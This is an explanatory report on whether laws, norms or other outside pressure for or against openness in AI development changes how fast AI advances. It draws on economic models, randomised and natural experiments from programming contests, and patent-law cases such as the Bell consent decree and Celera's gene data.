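# Does outside pressure for or against openness change how fast AI advances?

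## Why an outside push for openness could speed AI up or slow it down

Openness in AI development means sharing papers, code, data and trained models. Some developers let anyone download and alter a finished model, while others keep the model on their own computers and sell access to it over the internet. How much a developer shares depends partly on its business plan and partly on outside pressure from laws, professional customs and government orders, which can push it to share more or less than it otherwise would.

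If every developer has to publish more, AI might improve faster, because researchers can build on each other's work. It might also improve more slowly, because a discovery that everyone can copy earns its discoverer less. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the effect on speed was "somewhat unclear but plausibly positive" when a single developer decides to open up, but "ambiguous" when a regulation or a change of custom makes every developer more open.

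### What the terms cover

*Openness* is how much a developer shares of its papers, code, data and model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run it. Bostrom describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", meaning that a developer can share some of these things and not others, and can share more or less of each. His working definition covers source code, platforms, algorithms and scientific ideas, but not weights, which many later disputes have been about.

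*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of models that differ in how open they are. Alibaba's Qwen models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download their weights, whether or not the developer also publishes its training data and code. The software company Notion builds one of its features on Anthropic's Claude through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model whose weights the developer keeps private.

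Open weights let outsiders use and adapt a model, while a paper on how to train a model helps them build the next one. However, Krakovna (2016) points out in *Clopen AI* that outsiders often struggle to reproduce a neural network's results from the paper alone, because so much depends on tuning its settings. A rule requiring open weights could therefore affect the speed of AI progress quite differently from a rule requiring open methods.

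*Exogenous pressure* is a norm, law or rule from outside a developer that pushes it to share more or less than it would choose. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires certain AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. Pressure can also come from a penalty rather than a direct order to publish. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) places every release on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public, with no limits on use). In the model, a regulator picks a point on this scale, and developers can stay below it if they pay a penalty.

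*Unilateral openness* means that one developer chooses to share more while the rules for everyone else stay the same. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models under a permissive licence but kept its flagship models proprietary.

People confuse the last two terms most often. The *rate of technical advance* is how fast the best achievable performance improves. *Diffusion* is the spread of existing techniques to more users and developers. Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models in August 2026. That is diffusion on a very large scale, but it doesn't by itself show whether the best model in the world improved any sooner. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison of real models, the closed models perform best in each generation, and open-weight models match the closed models of an earlier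 period. The release of the closed model is the advance, and the release of a comparable open model some months later is mostly diffusion, though the open model may contain new techniques of its own.

### Sharing existing work spreads it quickly

Bostrom starts with the short term, which he finds relatively simple. Software and knowledge about algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others. If a developer releases code it has already written, more people can use it at almost no extra cost, and existing techniques spread sooner. He expected this gain to be small because much AI research was already public when he wrote. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their work at conferences and posted it online.

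Even this first step has an exception when a rule opens up the information but does not set the price. Xu and colleagues model an established developer that charges a fee for its model, a "deployer" that adapts the model for users, and a rival developer that arrives in a second period. The deployer learns by doing, so the longer it works with the first model, the less that model costs to adapt. When this learning is strong, the established developer does best by charging a low fee at first, because the deployer then gains experience, stays, and pays fees later.

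Suppose a regulator requires full openness. The public material also makes the rival's model easier to adapt, and the deployer will leave. The established developer no longer has a reason to charge a low fee to keep the deployer, so it raises the fee. The higher fee can reduce adaptation in the first period by more than the extra openness increases it. When the resulting loss of welfare also exceeds the later gain from easier use of the rival's model, Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap". Outside those conditions, the requirement does not harm welfare and may improve it, and the trap can vanish if the deployer can carry its experience over to the new model. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, so the trap concerns diffusion. The effect on the frontier depends on who pays for research.

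### A general rule also changes what research earns

Bostrom defines the medium term as a period long enough for significant new research to happen and reach practical use. Over that period, a rule for openness affects future discoveries as well as existing ones. Here he draws on an old argument from economics.

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that some monopoly power can be good for innovation. In a related 1962 analysis, Kenneth Arrow explained why competitive markets have trouble paying for ideas. Anyone can use a basic idea once it is known, so a firm without market power cannot collect much of the value it has created. Economists call the share it does collect the idea's *appropriability*. When appropriability is high, the owner charges more than the idea costs to use, and some people who would have benefited go without. But the prospect of those profits pays for the research in the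 first place, which leads to more inventions later.

Suppose a laboratory can spend $100 million to find a training method that would be worth $300 million to the whole industry. If it can keep the method secret and capture half the value, it earns $150 million, so the research is worth funding. If a rule requires it to publish and its share falls to 30%, it expects only $90 million and drops the project. The industry then gets the method later or not at all. If this happens across many projects, a rule meant to spread knowledge results in fewer discoveries.

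How far the share falls will differ between developers, and the model by Qiu and colleagues gives some idea of how. In it a general-purpose developer chooses an openness level ω. A specialist firm then improves the model, and the two share the revenue. With the simplest revenue function, the specialist's improvement comes to

ω × (1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) / 2

where δ is the developer's negotiated share of the revenue from a closed model and c is the cost of running the model. The developer itself keeps a share of εω + δ(1 − ω), where ε stands for what it gains in reputation from being open. Take δ = 0.5, c = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 for illustration. Moving from fairly closed (ω = 0.25) to fully open (ω = 1) raises the specialist's improvement from 0.075 to 0.45, a sixfold increase in follow-on work. It also cuts the developer's share of the revenue from 42.5% to 20%.

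Whether openness raises the developer's earnings depends on its model's starting performance. In this version, revenue equals final performance. A weak model, with a starting performance of 0.1, earns its developer about 0.07 when fairly closed and 0.11 when fully open (before costs), because the specialist's work makes up most of the value. With a starting performance of 1, the same move lowers the developer's earnings from about 0.46 to 0.29. This agrees with the general result of Qiu and colleagues that developers prefer to close their models as the models improve.

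A general requirement to open up takes the most from developers whose models are already strong, and their spending is presumably what advances the frontier. The theoretical model does not show whether they would spend less, because it assumes that the developer has already paid for its starting performance before the regulator announces anything.

### What still pays when everyone can copy

Bostrom does not think that research would stop under such a rule, and he lists several reasons for a firm to keep inventing.

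One reason firms do their own research is *absorptive capacity*, the ability to understand and use what others discover. A firm that does no research of its own soon loses the ability to follow the field. A rule requiring openness doesn't remove this reason and perhaps strengthens it, because there is more published work to absorb.

Another is lead time. Copying an idea and getting it to work takes effort, so the originator is the only one using it for a while, even if the idea is public from the first day. Krakovna describes how difficult AI results are to reproduce, and this difficulty would lengthen the head start, at least where the developer publishes a paper without the code. If the rule also requires code and weights, the developer loses much of that head start. Bostrom adds that even a short period of exclusive knowledge can be worth money to someone who trades on it, for instance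 knowledge that an important new technology has become feasible.

An originator may also profit through *complementary assets*, things it owns that become more valuable because of the idea. Bostrom's example is a mining company that finds a better way to reach difficult ore. Other companies can copy the technique, but the inventor still profits from its own deposits. Similarly, a software firm may give its program away and sell technical support. Alibaba gives away the weights of its Qwen models and charges for hosting and running them on its cloud service. Computing power is probably the most important complementary asset in AI. Bostrom notes that if everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in their access to computation and data. A company with large data centres can thus earn a good deal from a method that its rivals also know.

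Researchers like to publish because it shows their skill to their peers and to other employers. Bostrom thinks this motive is strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain. Laboratories that allow publication find it easier to hire them. Bostrom does not spell this out, but a rule requiring every laboratory to allow publication would remove that hiring advantage, while researchers would still want to do impressive public work.

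*Open Source Software*, a survey of the economics of freely shared code, also lists people's own need for software among their incentives to write it. An AI laboratory that wants a better coding assistant for its own engineers has a reason to build one even if it cannot stop others from copying it.

Bostrom weighs two gains in efficiency against any loss of spending. Researchers at different organisations would repeat less of each other's work because they would know what the others had tried. And in a regime without patents, firms would save the cost of getting through "patent thickets", the overlapping claims that an inventor must clear before selling a new product. A rule that only forbids trade secrecy would reduce duplication but leave the thickets in place, because patented ideas are already published and others still can't use them without permission. It could even add to the thickets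 if firms that can no longer rely on secrecy apply for more patents.

All this replaces some of the original incentive, but how much is an empirical question. In the example above, the laboratory's share of a $300 million method fell from 50% to 30%. If a long head start and a large data centre kept the share above one third, the project would still go ahead. Bostrom concludes that there may be no general answer, and that whether openness speeds AI up or slows it down depends on the context and the form of openness.

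### One developer's choice and a rule for everyone

He views unilateral openness more favourably because it seems to avoid the main drawback of sharing, which is a weaker incentive to invest. If one laboratory shares more than is commercially sensible, perhaps for altruistic reasons, other researchers can build on what it releases. The other laboratories still have the right to keep their own secrets, so their reasons to invest seem unchanged.

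This depends on Bostrom's explicit assumption that the generous laboratory would otherwise have spent the income it gives up on consumption with no effect on technology. If it would have spent the money on research, its generosity also reduces its research. The assumption looks doubtful for a laboratory that puts all its revenue into the next model.

Another, less obvious objection is that free products may hurt the business of everyone who sells something similar. *Growth Effects Of Nonproprietary Innovation* (Saint-Paul, 2003) works this out in a model of economic growth, and Bostrom cites it as a reason for caution. In the model, firms invent new goods and hold a monopoly on each one, while a fixed number of philanthropists invent goods and give the designs away. The philanthropists cost the economy nothing, and every new good, from either group, makes the next invention cheaper, so one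 would expect more philanthropists to mean more growth.

When philanthropists give away inventions, total growth rises in the short run. But goods based on those inventions sell at cost, while proprietary goods sell at a markup, so consumers move some of their spending to the cheaper goods. Profits in the proprietary sector fall, and fewer firms find it worthwhile to invent. In the long run, the lost commercial inventions can outnumber the donated ones, in which case total growth falls.

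The working paper, Saint-Paul (2002), *Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation*, gives a condition for this. Let μ be the price of a proprietary good divided by its cost, so that μ = 1.5 means a markup of 50%. A small amount of philanthropy can raise long-run growth only if

μ + μ^(−μ/(μ − 1)) > 2

The left side is about 1.45 for a markup of 10%, 1.8 for 50%, 1.97 for 70% and 2.07 for 80%. So in this model, free inventions lower long-run growth when the markup is below roughly 70%. Above that, they may raise growth because the commercial sector is profitable enough to bear the loss. The condition assumes that people do not discount the future. If they do, the threshold is higher. In one worked case, with a markup of about 43% and growth of 1% a year, adding a little philanthropy reduces both growth and welfare.

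Saint-Paul thinks the basic version of the model understates the harm from philanthropy. Real volunteers might design things for themselves instead of for customers, copy a product that a firm already sells, or be people who would otherwise have worked for a firm, and each of these would increase the harm. However, the model's philanthropists give away finished goods that compete with goods for sale. This fairly describes a laboratory that releases a free chatbot model as good as the paid ones. It fits much less well for a laboratory that publishes a theorem or a cheaper way to train, which commercial developers can use themselves. Bostrom similarly expects a philanthropic funder to speed progress by being open mainly when the research is theoretical or improves a process, rather than when it produces a direct competitor to commercial products.

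A second model by the same economist points the other way. In *Information sharing and cumulative innovation in business networks*, Saint-Paul (2003) assumes that each innovation makes the next one possible, and that competing firms each discover the next one at some average rate. If the firms keep their discoveries secret, each advances at its own pace, but if they all share, every firm can build on any firm's discovery, and ten firms advance ten times as fast as one.

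A firm that shares loses its temporary lead, but all its rivals can then start work on the next step, and the firm gets the result when one of them succeeds. Under some conditions this gain outweighs the loss, and firms share out of self-interest, with no need to punish those who don't. In the version of Saint-Paul's model where firms choose how much research to do, more research by one firm leads the others to do more too, because faster improvements by rivals make a firm's own discovery more valuable. In that case sharing would increase research spending, the opposite of what Schumpeter's argument suggests.

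Secrecy is also always a stable outcome, because a firm that expects its rivals to keep everything secret has no reason to share anything. An industry could therefore remain secretive even when it would advance faster if firms were open, and outside pressure might move it to openness. Saint-Paul gives Silicon Valley as an example of such informal pressure. Courts there did little to enforce trade secrets, and firms that sued departing employees faced disapproval from other firms, investors and recruits.

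I would be easy to conclude that cumulative technologies like AI belong to the second model and need not worry about the first.

But the result depends on how much a lead is worth. In Saint-Paul's demand example, sharing becomes harder to sustain as the number of firms grows, because being ahead of many rivals is more profitable than being ahead of a few. AI developers that expect a large reward for being first would be reluctant to share for the same reason.

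### Putting sizes on the two effects

All these arguments concern how much a given amount of research achieves or how much research people do. This report uses its own simple accounting model to illustrate the two separately.

pace = productivity × effort^λ

Pace is the rate of technical advance. Productivity covers everything that helps the same effort produce more progress, such as access to other people's results and less duplication. Effort is the total that developers put in, including salaries and computing. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how strongly pace responds to effort. If λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by only about 41%, perhaps because the extra researchers have worse ideas to work on or get in each other's way.

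If a rule for openness raises productivity by 15% and cuts effort by 20%, the new pace is 1.15 × 0.8^λ times the old one.

| λ | Change in pace |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | about +9% |
| 0.5 | about +3% |
| 0.63 | about 0 |
| 0.75 | about −3% |
| 1 | −8% |

The rule switches from speeding AI up to slowing it down as λ rises past about 0.63, which is the logarithm of 1.15 divided by the logarithm of 1/0.8. Two people could therefore agree about the rule's effects on sharing and spending but disagree about whether it speeds AI up, because they hold different views of λ. With the same 15% gain in productivity, a rule has no net effect on speed at a 13% cut in effort if λ = 1, and at a cut of about 24% if λ = 0.5.

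Bostrom's two conclusions fit this account fairly well. Unilateral openness raises productivity and, to a first approximation, doesn't change other developers' effort, so AI advances faster whatever the value of λ. A general rule changes both productivity and effort, usually in opposite directions, and without numbers nobody can tell which effect is larger. In Saint-Paul's first model, even unilateral openness lowers effort, while in the second, sharing raises it.

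Early evidence on a rule for openness will tend to look better than the final result. Researchers can read a new paper the week it is published, while a firm that has already bought its computers and hired its staff will take years to cut back. Similarly, free inventions always raise growth at first in Saint-Paul's model.

Among other simplifications, the formula treats all effort as alike, though a cut in effort at the leading laboratory may matter far more than the same cut elsewhere. It also treats λ as fixed, but a rule that reduced duplication might change it. The percentages in the example are invented, and the model is useful only for identifying which facts one would need.

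### Pressure to close is not the same thing in reverse

If a rule for openness raises productivity and lowers effort, one might expect a rule for secrecy to do the opposite. A secrecy rule does seem to lower productivity. When a government forbids developers to release certain models or papers, other researchers lose access to them and will repeat work they could have read about.

It does not follow that restricting openness would increase research effort. Effort rises only if the restriction makes research more profitable, and a ban on release affects developers who would otherwise have released their work, presumably for a reason. A company that gives away model weights to sell cloud services would lose customers for those services, and a laboratory that let its researchers publish would find it harder to hire. Developers that already kept their work secret would gain no new protection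 from a ban.

Such a developer might gain in a different way, by losing a free competitor. If the ban removes open models from the market, sellers of closed models can charge more, and they may put some of the extra profit into research. This is the reverse of Saint-Paul's crowding-out effect, and it would be strongest where the free models were close substitutes for the paid ones. For it to speed AI up overall, the extra research would have to more than replace the work that the restricted developers stop doing.

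In the accounting model, an exact reversal of the earlier example would divide productivity by 1.15, a fall of about 13%, and raise effort by 25%. The pace would then fall by about 3% if λ = 0.5 and rise by nearly 9% if λ = 1. If effort instead stayed the same, the pace would fall by 13% for every value of λ. Finding that forced sharing slowed an industry down would therefore be poor evidence that forced secrecy would speed it up.

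### Three questions for each case

Theory doesn't settle whether a push for openness speeds AI up or slows it down, so the rest of the answer has to come from cases where someone pushed for more or less openness and the results can be observed. The cases are programming contests, laws on the disclosure of inventions, wartime secrecy, the norms of AI researchers, laboratories that chose to become less open, and the rules of the European Union, the United States and China. The same three questions apply to each case.

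1. **Did the pressure come from outside?** A laboratory that stops publishing to protect its profits has made its own decision. Its profits presumably rise, or it expects them to, and so its case says little about what happens when a law imposes the same silence.

2. **Did the pressure change openness?** A rule can exempt most of the developers it names, or ask for things they already publish. If nobody shares more or less than before, any later change in speed must have another cause.

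3. **What happened to the pace, and against what comparison?** AI has improved under many different degrees of openness, so improvement after a rule proves nothing by itself. One needs some idea of how fast things would have gone without it. The best comparison is an experiment that assigns people to different rules at random. The next best is a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that affects some inventors or firms and not others. Without either, a before-and-after comparison has to carry the argument, and in a field where money, computing power and the number of researchers all change at once, it cannot carry much. The measure also has to be one of advance: a count of downloads or of adapted models would show diffusion, which can rise while the frontier slows down.

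## Programming contests that hid or revealed the best solution

The organiser of a programming contest decides whether everyone can read the leading program or only its writer can. Entrants have to accept this rule, so it is an outside pressure that changes openness. A computer scores every entry, which makes progress easy to measure, but finding a fair comparison is difficult.

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tests a general model of technical progress on a series of these contests. Competitors set about 2.3 times as many records when they could read the leading solution as when they could not.

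### A model of resets and refinements

The model is based on nine datasets, which together hold more than 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks. Four track research: superconducting materials, protein structures, AI benchmarks and biomedical prediction challenges. Three come from contests, on the websites Kaggle and TopCoder and in the programming language MATLAB. The other two are Formula 1 racing speeds and a laboratory experiment in which people took turns improving a wheel. Kaggle supplies about 5.8 million of the attempts.

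A record is an attempt that beats every earlier attempt at the same task. In all nine datasets, records came in bursts separated by long gaps, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take. Records became rarer as the number of attempts grew, but not as quickly as they would have if every attempt had been a random guess.

To explain this, Yin and Wang treat a solution as a bundle of many components, each with its own quality. An innovator can either replace every component at once (a *radical reset*) or keep the best existing solution and change one component until the whole improves, then move on to the next (an *incremental refinement*).

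If everyone made resets, the 100th attempt would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, the 1,000th a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the number of records after n attempts would be roughly ln n, the natural logarithm of n. Refinements do much better because they keep what already works, and each success opens up a new component to improve. Their chance of setting a record falls only about as fast as 1/ln n. With a share p of attempts going to refinements, the expected number of records is

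S(n) ~ p × n/ln n + (1 − p) × ln n

Openness affects p because people who cannot see the best solution cannot refine it. They either refine a weaker one of their own or try to leap past the hidden one.

After 1,000 attempts, ln n is about 6.9 and n/ln n is about 145. The formula then gives about 76 records if half the attempts are refinements (p = 0.5) and about 34 if a fifth are (p = 0.2). The derivation drops constants, so these figures are not forecasts and only the comparison between them is meaningful. The contest with more refinement sets a little over twice as many records. The two values of p are examples, so it is a coincidence that this ratio is close to the measured 2.3.

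The second term of the formula, which counts records from resets, falls instead, from about 5.5 at p = 0.2 to about 3.5 at p = 0.5. Yin and Wang also assume that resets vary in quality by more than all the accumulated refinements combined, so the lost records would be the biggest ones. So even in their model, openness brings many more small advances and slightly fewer large ones.

### Two hidden days in the MATLAB contests

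*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules of 19 week-long contests that MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, ran between 1998 and 2012. Each contest set a problem that nobody could solve exactly in the time available, so there was always room to improve. On average, about 120 people entered each contest and submitted about 2,400 programs between them.

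In the first six contests, each program and its score became public as soon as the system had evaluated it. In 2004 the organisers changed the rules, and each of the remaining 13 contests began with two hidden days before everything became public.

Yin and Wang compared the hidden days with the same stretch of the earlier, fully open contests. They also compared the hidden and open phases within each of the later contests. Both comparisons favoured openness, but nobody assigned the rules at random. The fully open contests had different problems and a different set of contestants. Within the later contests, the open phase always came second, after contestants had spent two days working separately. Once they could read each other's programs, they may have set a burst of records just by combining them. But records usually get rarer as a contest goes on, which would make the open phase look worse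 than it was.

The hidden days hid scores as well as code. On the first day contestants did not learn even their own scores, and on the second they learned only their own rank. Improving a program is hard without knowing whether the last change helped, so the missing scores could explain some of the 2.3-fold difference.

Records differ in how much they improve the score. Miu and colleagues sorted the programs that took the lead into "tweaks", which closely resembled the previous leader, and "leaps", which did not. Tweaks were 16 times as common, but the average leap improved the score about 11 times as much. Leaps therefore made up only 6% of these records but about 40% of the total improvement. If a rule change doubled the number of successful tweaks and halved the number of successful leaps, the number of records would rise by about 90% and the total improvement by about 40%. So a 2.3-fold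 rise in records could come with a much smaller rise in the pace of advance.

### Copying the leader and exploring alternatives

When contestants could read the leading program, most copied it. Half of all entries were near-copies of the current leader, and fewer than 4% consisted mostly of new lines. The best program at the end scored on average 40 times better than the first, but the variety of code shrank as each contest went on. Miu and colleagues warn that people may keep polishing the leading approach because so much work has already gone into it, and give little attention to a better one that starts out behind.

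*Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020) found that contestants were most likely to succeed if they sometimes worked from the leading program and sometimes tried their own approach. Those who almost always or almost never copied the leader rarely took the lead. Contestants also copied programs by people who had led before, even when better ones were available, so some copying was based on reputation rather than quality.

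If the best solution is secret, only its owner can refine it. The model implies that record holders will then pull away from everyone else, and Yin and Wang checked this in data-science contests where solutions stayed secret. The record holders' chance of setting another record on the nth attempt fell roughly as 1/ln n, and everyone else's chance fell roughly as 1/n. Between the 100th and the 1,000th attempt, that means the record holders' chance falls by a third and everyone else's by 90%.

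Skill may explain part of this gap. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2021), a study of Kaggle contests, attributes about 40% of the variation in scores to lasting differences between teams. The team that holds a record is probably better than its rivals, so it might keep setting records even if they could read its code.

### A randomised test in computational biology

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, avoided several of these problems by assigning the disclosure rule at random. They recruited 733 TopCoder members for a two-week contest. The task, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that identifies the gene segments that make up each of 100,000 genetic sequences, as accurately and quickly as possible.

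The experimenters split the participants into three groups of about 244 with similar skill. In the first group, nobody could read anyone else's code until the contest ended. In the second, everyone could read each submission as soon as it arrived. The third group followed the first rule for one week and the second rule for the next. All three groups could see scores and rankings, so this experiment, unlike the MATLAB contests, isolates the effect of seeing code.

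Each of the two main groups competed for $2,000. In the secret group, the money went to the five best programs each week. In the open group, half went to the five best programs and half to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had built on.

| | Secret until the end | Secret for a week, then open | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
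| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th-percentile score | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness discouraged people from taking part. In the open group, 14% submitted anything, compared with 19% in the secret group. Those who submitted reported working an average of 10.0 hours in the open group and 14.1 in the secret group, though only about 60% of them answered the question about hours. If their answers are typical, the open group worked about 330 hours in total and the secret group about 650.

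Submissions fell even further, by 69%, but effort probably fell by less, because people who can read about others' failed attempts need to make fewer of their own. Boudreau and Lakhani also suggest that some participants delayed submitting to avoid helping their rivals.

The open group produced the best program even though it worked about half as many hours. Of its 33 active members, 30 read other people's code, looking at an average of 34 submissions each, mostly in the first week. In the accounting model, the gain in productivity more than made up for the loss of effort. The gain was concentrated at the top, where the 90th-percentile score doubled, while the median was slightly lower than in the secret group.

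Yin and Wang's formula omits this effect on effort because it takes the number of attempts as given. It gives about 16 records for a secret contest with 319 attempts and p = 0.2, and about 13 for an open one with 99 attempts and p = 0.5, so the drop in attempts would cancel the advantage of openness. Yet the open group in the experiment finished with a much better program, which is another reason not to judge progress by counting records.

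The open group also tried 30% fewer approaches, but this didn't hurt its results because it settled on good ones. When Boudreau and Lakhani ranked all the approaches in the experiment by the best score anyone achieved with them, every submission from the open group used one from the top half. On a problem where the early leader chooses a poor approach, the same convergence could keep the whole group from finding a better one, and a secretive group with more independent ideas might win.

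Boudreau and Lakhani say that the better performance under openness is not a general result, but they expect the trade-off between reuse and incentives to apply elsewhere. They ran each rule only once, to keep the groups large, so one exceptional programmer could have made a big difference to the best score. Reassuringly, the group that switched rules halfway came between the other two on entry, submissions, approaches and best score, though not on the median.

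The prize structure makes the result on effort harder to interpret. First prize in the open group was $250 a week instead of $500, because half the money rewarded earlier contributions. Some people may have stayed away because of the smaller first prize, not because others could read their code. But without any payment for earlier contributions, the incentive to submit useful code early would have been even weaker. A law that only required publication would not include such a payment.

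### Showing the scores but not the solutions

Lemus and Marshall studied another kind of openness, in which a contest reveals how well everyone is doing but keeps their methods secret. A public leaderboard might lead trailing teams to give up, or it might show a team that it needs to keep working, so we can't tell from theory alone whether it helps.

One study used data from 57 Kaggle contests with an average prize of about $30,000. All the contests had a leaderboard, so the study simulated how they would have gone without one. In this model, each team finishes a submission and then decides whether its chance of winning justifies the effort of making another. The leaderboard was estimated to increase submissions by about 21% and the top score by an average of 1.7%. The stronger teams accounted for the increase. In about a fifth of the contests, however, the leaderboard lowered the top score.

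Lemus and Marshall then ran an experiment that did not depend on the model. They created 44 small contests, each with five students, and randomly gave half the contests a leaderboard. The students had ten days to solve a simple prediction problem for a $50 gift card. About the same number of students entered both kinds of contest, but the contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions each and the others about 8. Top scores were also clearly higher with a leaderboard.

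Seeing rivals' scores therefore made people try harder, but in Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment they tried less when they could see rivals' code. An AI laboratory can easily publish its benchmark results while keeping its training methods secret. Its rivals then learn how far behind they are, as they would from a contest leaderboard, which may spur them on, but they learn little about how to catch up. A rule requiring developers to publish test results could therefore affect research spending quite differently from a rule requiring them to publish methods.

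### From contest prizes to research budgets

These contests differ from the AI industry mainly in who pays. A contest sponsor fixes the prize in advance, so copying among competitors may change who wins but not the size of the prize. When an AI laboratory funds research from its expected profits, copying can reduce those profits.

The stakes in the contests were also small. MathWorks gave winners prizes such as a branded T-shirt, and most contestants were competing for reputation, which copying does not reduce and may increase. On Kaggle, Lemus and Marshall put the average cost of a submission at about $171. People will risk an evening's work under rules that would deter a company from funding a new data centre. The contests are therefore much better evidence of openness's effect on productivity than on investment. Boudreau and Lakhani found a large fall in effort under openness even with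 the total prize held fixed, and the fall could be larger for a laboratory, unless complementary assets such as data centres protect its income.

The productivity gain may not fully carry over to AI research either. Anyone in a MATLAB contest could take the leading program, change a few lines and submit the result. A researcher who reads how a leading laboratory trained its latest model usually cannot repeat or improve on the training without a very large amount of computing power, so disclosing the methods behind the largest training runs helps only the few organisations that have it. The contests are a closer match for work that many people can afford, such as adapting a model whose weights are public or testing a new algorithm on a small scale.

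Yin and Wang expect their findings to apply to frontier AI. They predict that open AI ecosystems will accumulate advances faster, and that in closed ones the leaders will keep improving while everyone else finds it harder to advance. They did not test these predictions. Their evidence on disclosure comes from the MATLAB contests, and they used their AI data, which cover 385 benchmark tasks, to study general patterns in records.

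How much secrecy slows progress could also depend on how concentrated the research is. If 120 contestants of similar ability cannot see one another's programs, 119 of them lose the chance to refine the best one. If a handful of laboratories do most of the frontier research, each can still refine its own best model, and the loss from secrecy is presumably smaller. The loss would be greater if people outside those laboratories had ideas that the insiders lacked.

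Finally, the contests lasted a week or two, except those on Kaggle, which typically ran for about three months. In that time people can copy a good idea, but the harm from committing early to the wrong approach may never become apparent. AI developers have been building on one another's work for years, so the approaches nobody explored could matter more than they did in a two-week contest.

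## Laws that forced inventions into the open

Changes in patent law are better evidence than programming contests of how openness affects companies that pay for their own research. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, and in return the owner publishes how the invention works. Governments have sometimes changed this bargain by making owners license their patents or making applicants publish sooner.

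A legal change that opens up inventions usually affects some and not others, so economists can compare the two groups. Most of these economists found that opening up an invention increased the work based on it, by about 15% to 40%. Inventors also kept inventing. However, none of them faced a permanent rule that took away exclusive use of their future inventions, as a general requirement to publish AI research might.

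### Permission to use what others had patented

The Bell System ran most of the American telephone network and made its own equipment. The US government sued it for shutting competitors out of the equipment market. The 1956 settlement, a consent decree, required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied how other inventors then used Bell's patents. They paired these patents with exactly matching ones from other owners and compared how often new patents cited each group over the next five years, since a new patent lists the earlier ones it builds on. In a working-paper version, Watzinger and colleagues (2017) put the increase in citations at 17% and attributed most of it to young and small companies. That is encouraging if start-ups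 tend to produce the more radical inventions, as Watzinger and colleagues note.

The increase lasted, but it occurred only outside telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues point out that the decree allowed Bell to remain a monopolist that both made telephone equipment and ran the network. A newcomer could now use Bell's patents to build a better switchboard, but this was little help because Bell, the main potential buyer, still made its own. A rule that opened up AI methods could also do little for newcomers if a few companies controlled most of the computing power or the main ways of reaching users.

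The study's main weakness is that it relies on citations, which show that more inventors built on Bell's work, but not how much better the resulting technology was. Some firms may also have become more willing to cite Bell once they no longer had to pay for a licence. And citations to old patents cannot show whether Bell itself did less research after 1956.

Patents can restrict academic research too. The chemical company DuPont held rights to certain genetically engineered mice, which biologists use to study disease. In the late 1990s, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, reached agreements that made some of these mice cheaper for academics to use.

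*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked each kind of mouse to the scientific paper that described it, then compared papers on mice covered by the agreements with papers on other mice, before and after the change. In an early version of the study, citations to papers on the newly accessible mice rose by 20% to 40% relative to the others, according to *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010).

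More new researchers entered the field, and they explored a wider range of questions. But in the programming contests, openness reduced variety because most people copied the leading program. This is probably because contestants were all trying to raise the same score, so it made sense to start from the best entry, while biologists with access to a new mouse can each use it to study a different disease. AI research includes both kinds of work, so openness might reduce the variety of approaches to getting the top benchmark score while widening the range of things people try with existing models.

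Murray and colleagues argued in an early draft that openness also increases the incentive to do basic research. They found only that scientists did not create fewer new mice after the agreements, which fits this argument but doesn't confirm it. The main limitation is that this evidence comes from academics, who depend on grants and reputation. A scientist who creates a mouse gains when others use it and cite the work, while a company that pays for research out of sales may lose money when others use its work.

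### Genes that one company controlled for up to two years

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read all human DNA, began in 1990. From 1996, its laboratories had to post new data online within 24 hours. In 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would read the whole genome within three years. Celera published a draft in 2001 and then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued until 2003.

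Celera's draft genome included 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, that the public project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could look at them on Celera's website, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. But nobody could redistribute the data, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Celera enforced these terms through contracts rather than patents. Its control over a gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene again, in 2002 or 2003. The pressure on Celera to open up came from a competitor that had to publish everything, not from a law.

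By 2009, the average Celera gene had attracted 1.2 scientific publications, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap, though, arose because the public laboratories had first gone after genes of known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease, which left Celera with less promising ones.

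To deal with this, Williams took account of how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001, and she followed the same genes before and after Celera lost control of them. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced again in 2002 with the 635 it sequenced again in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict in which of the two years a gene would be sequenced again.

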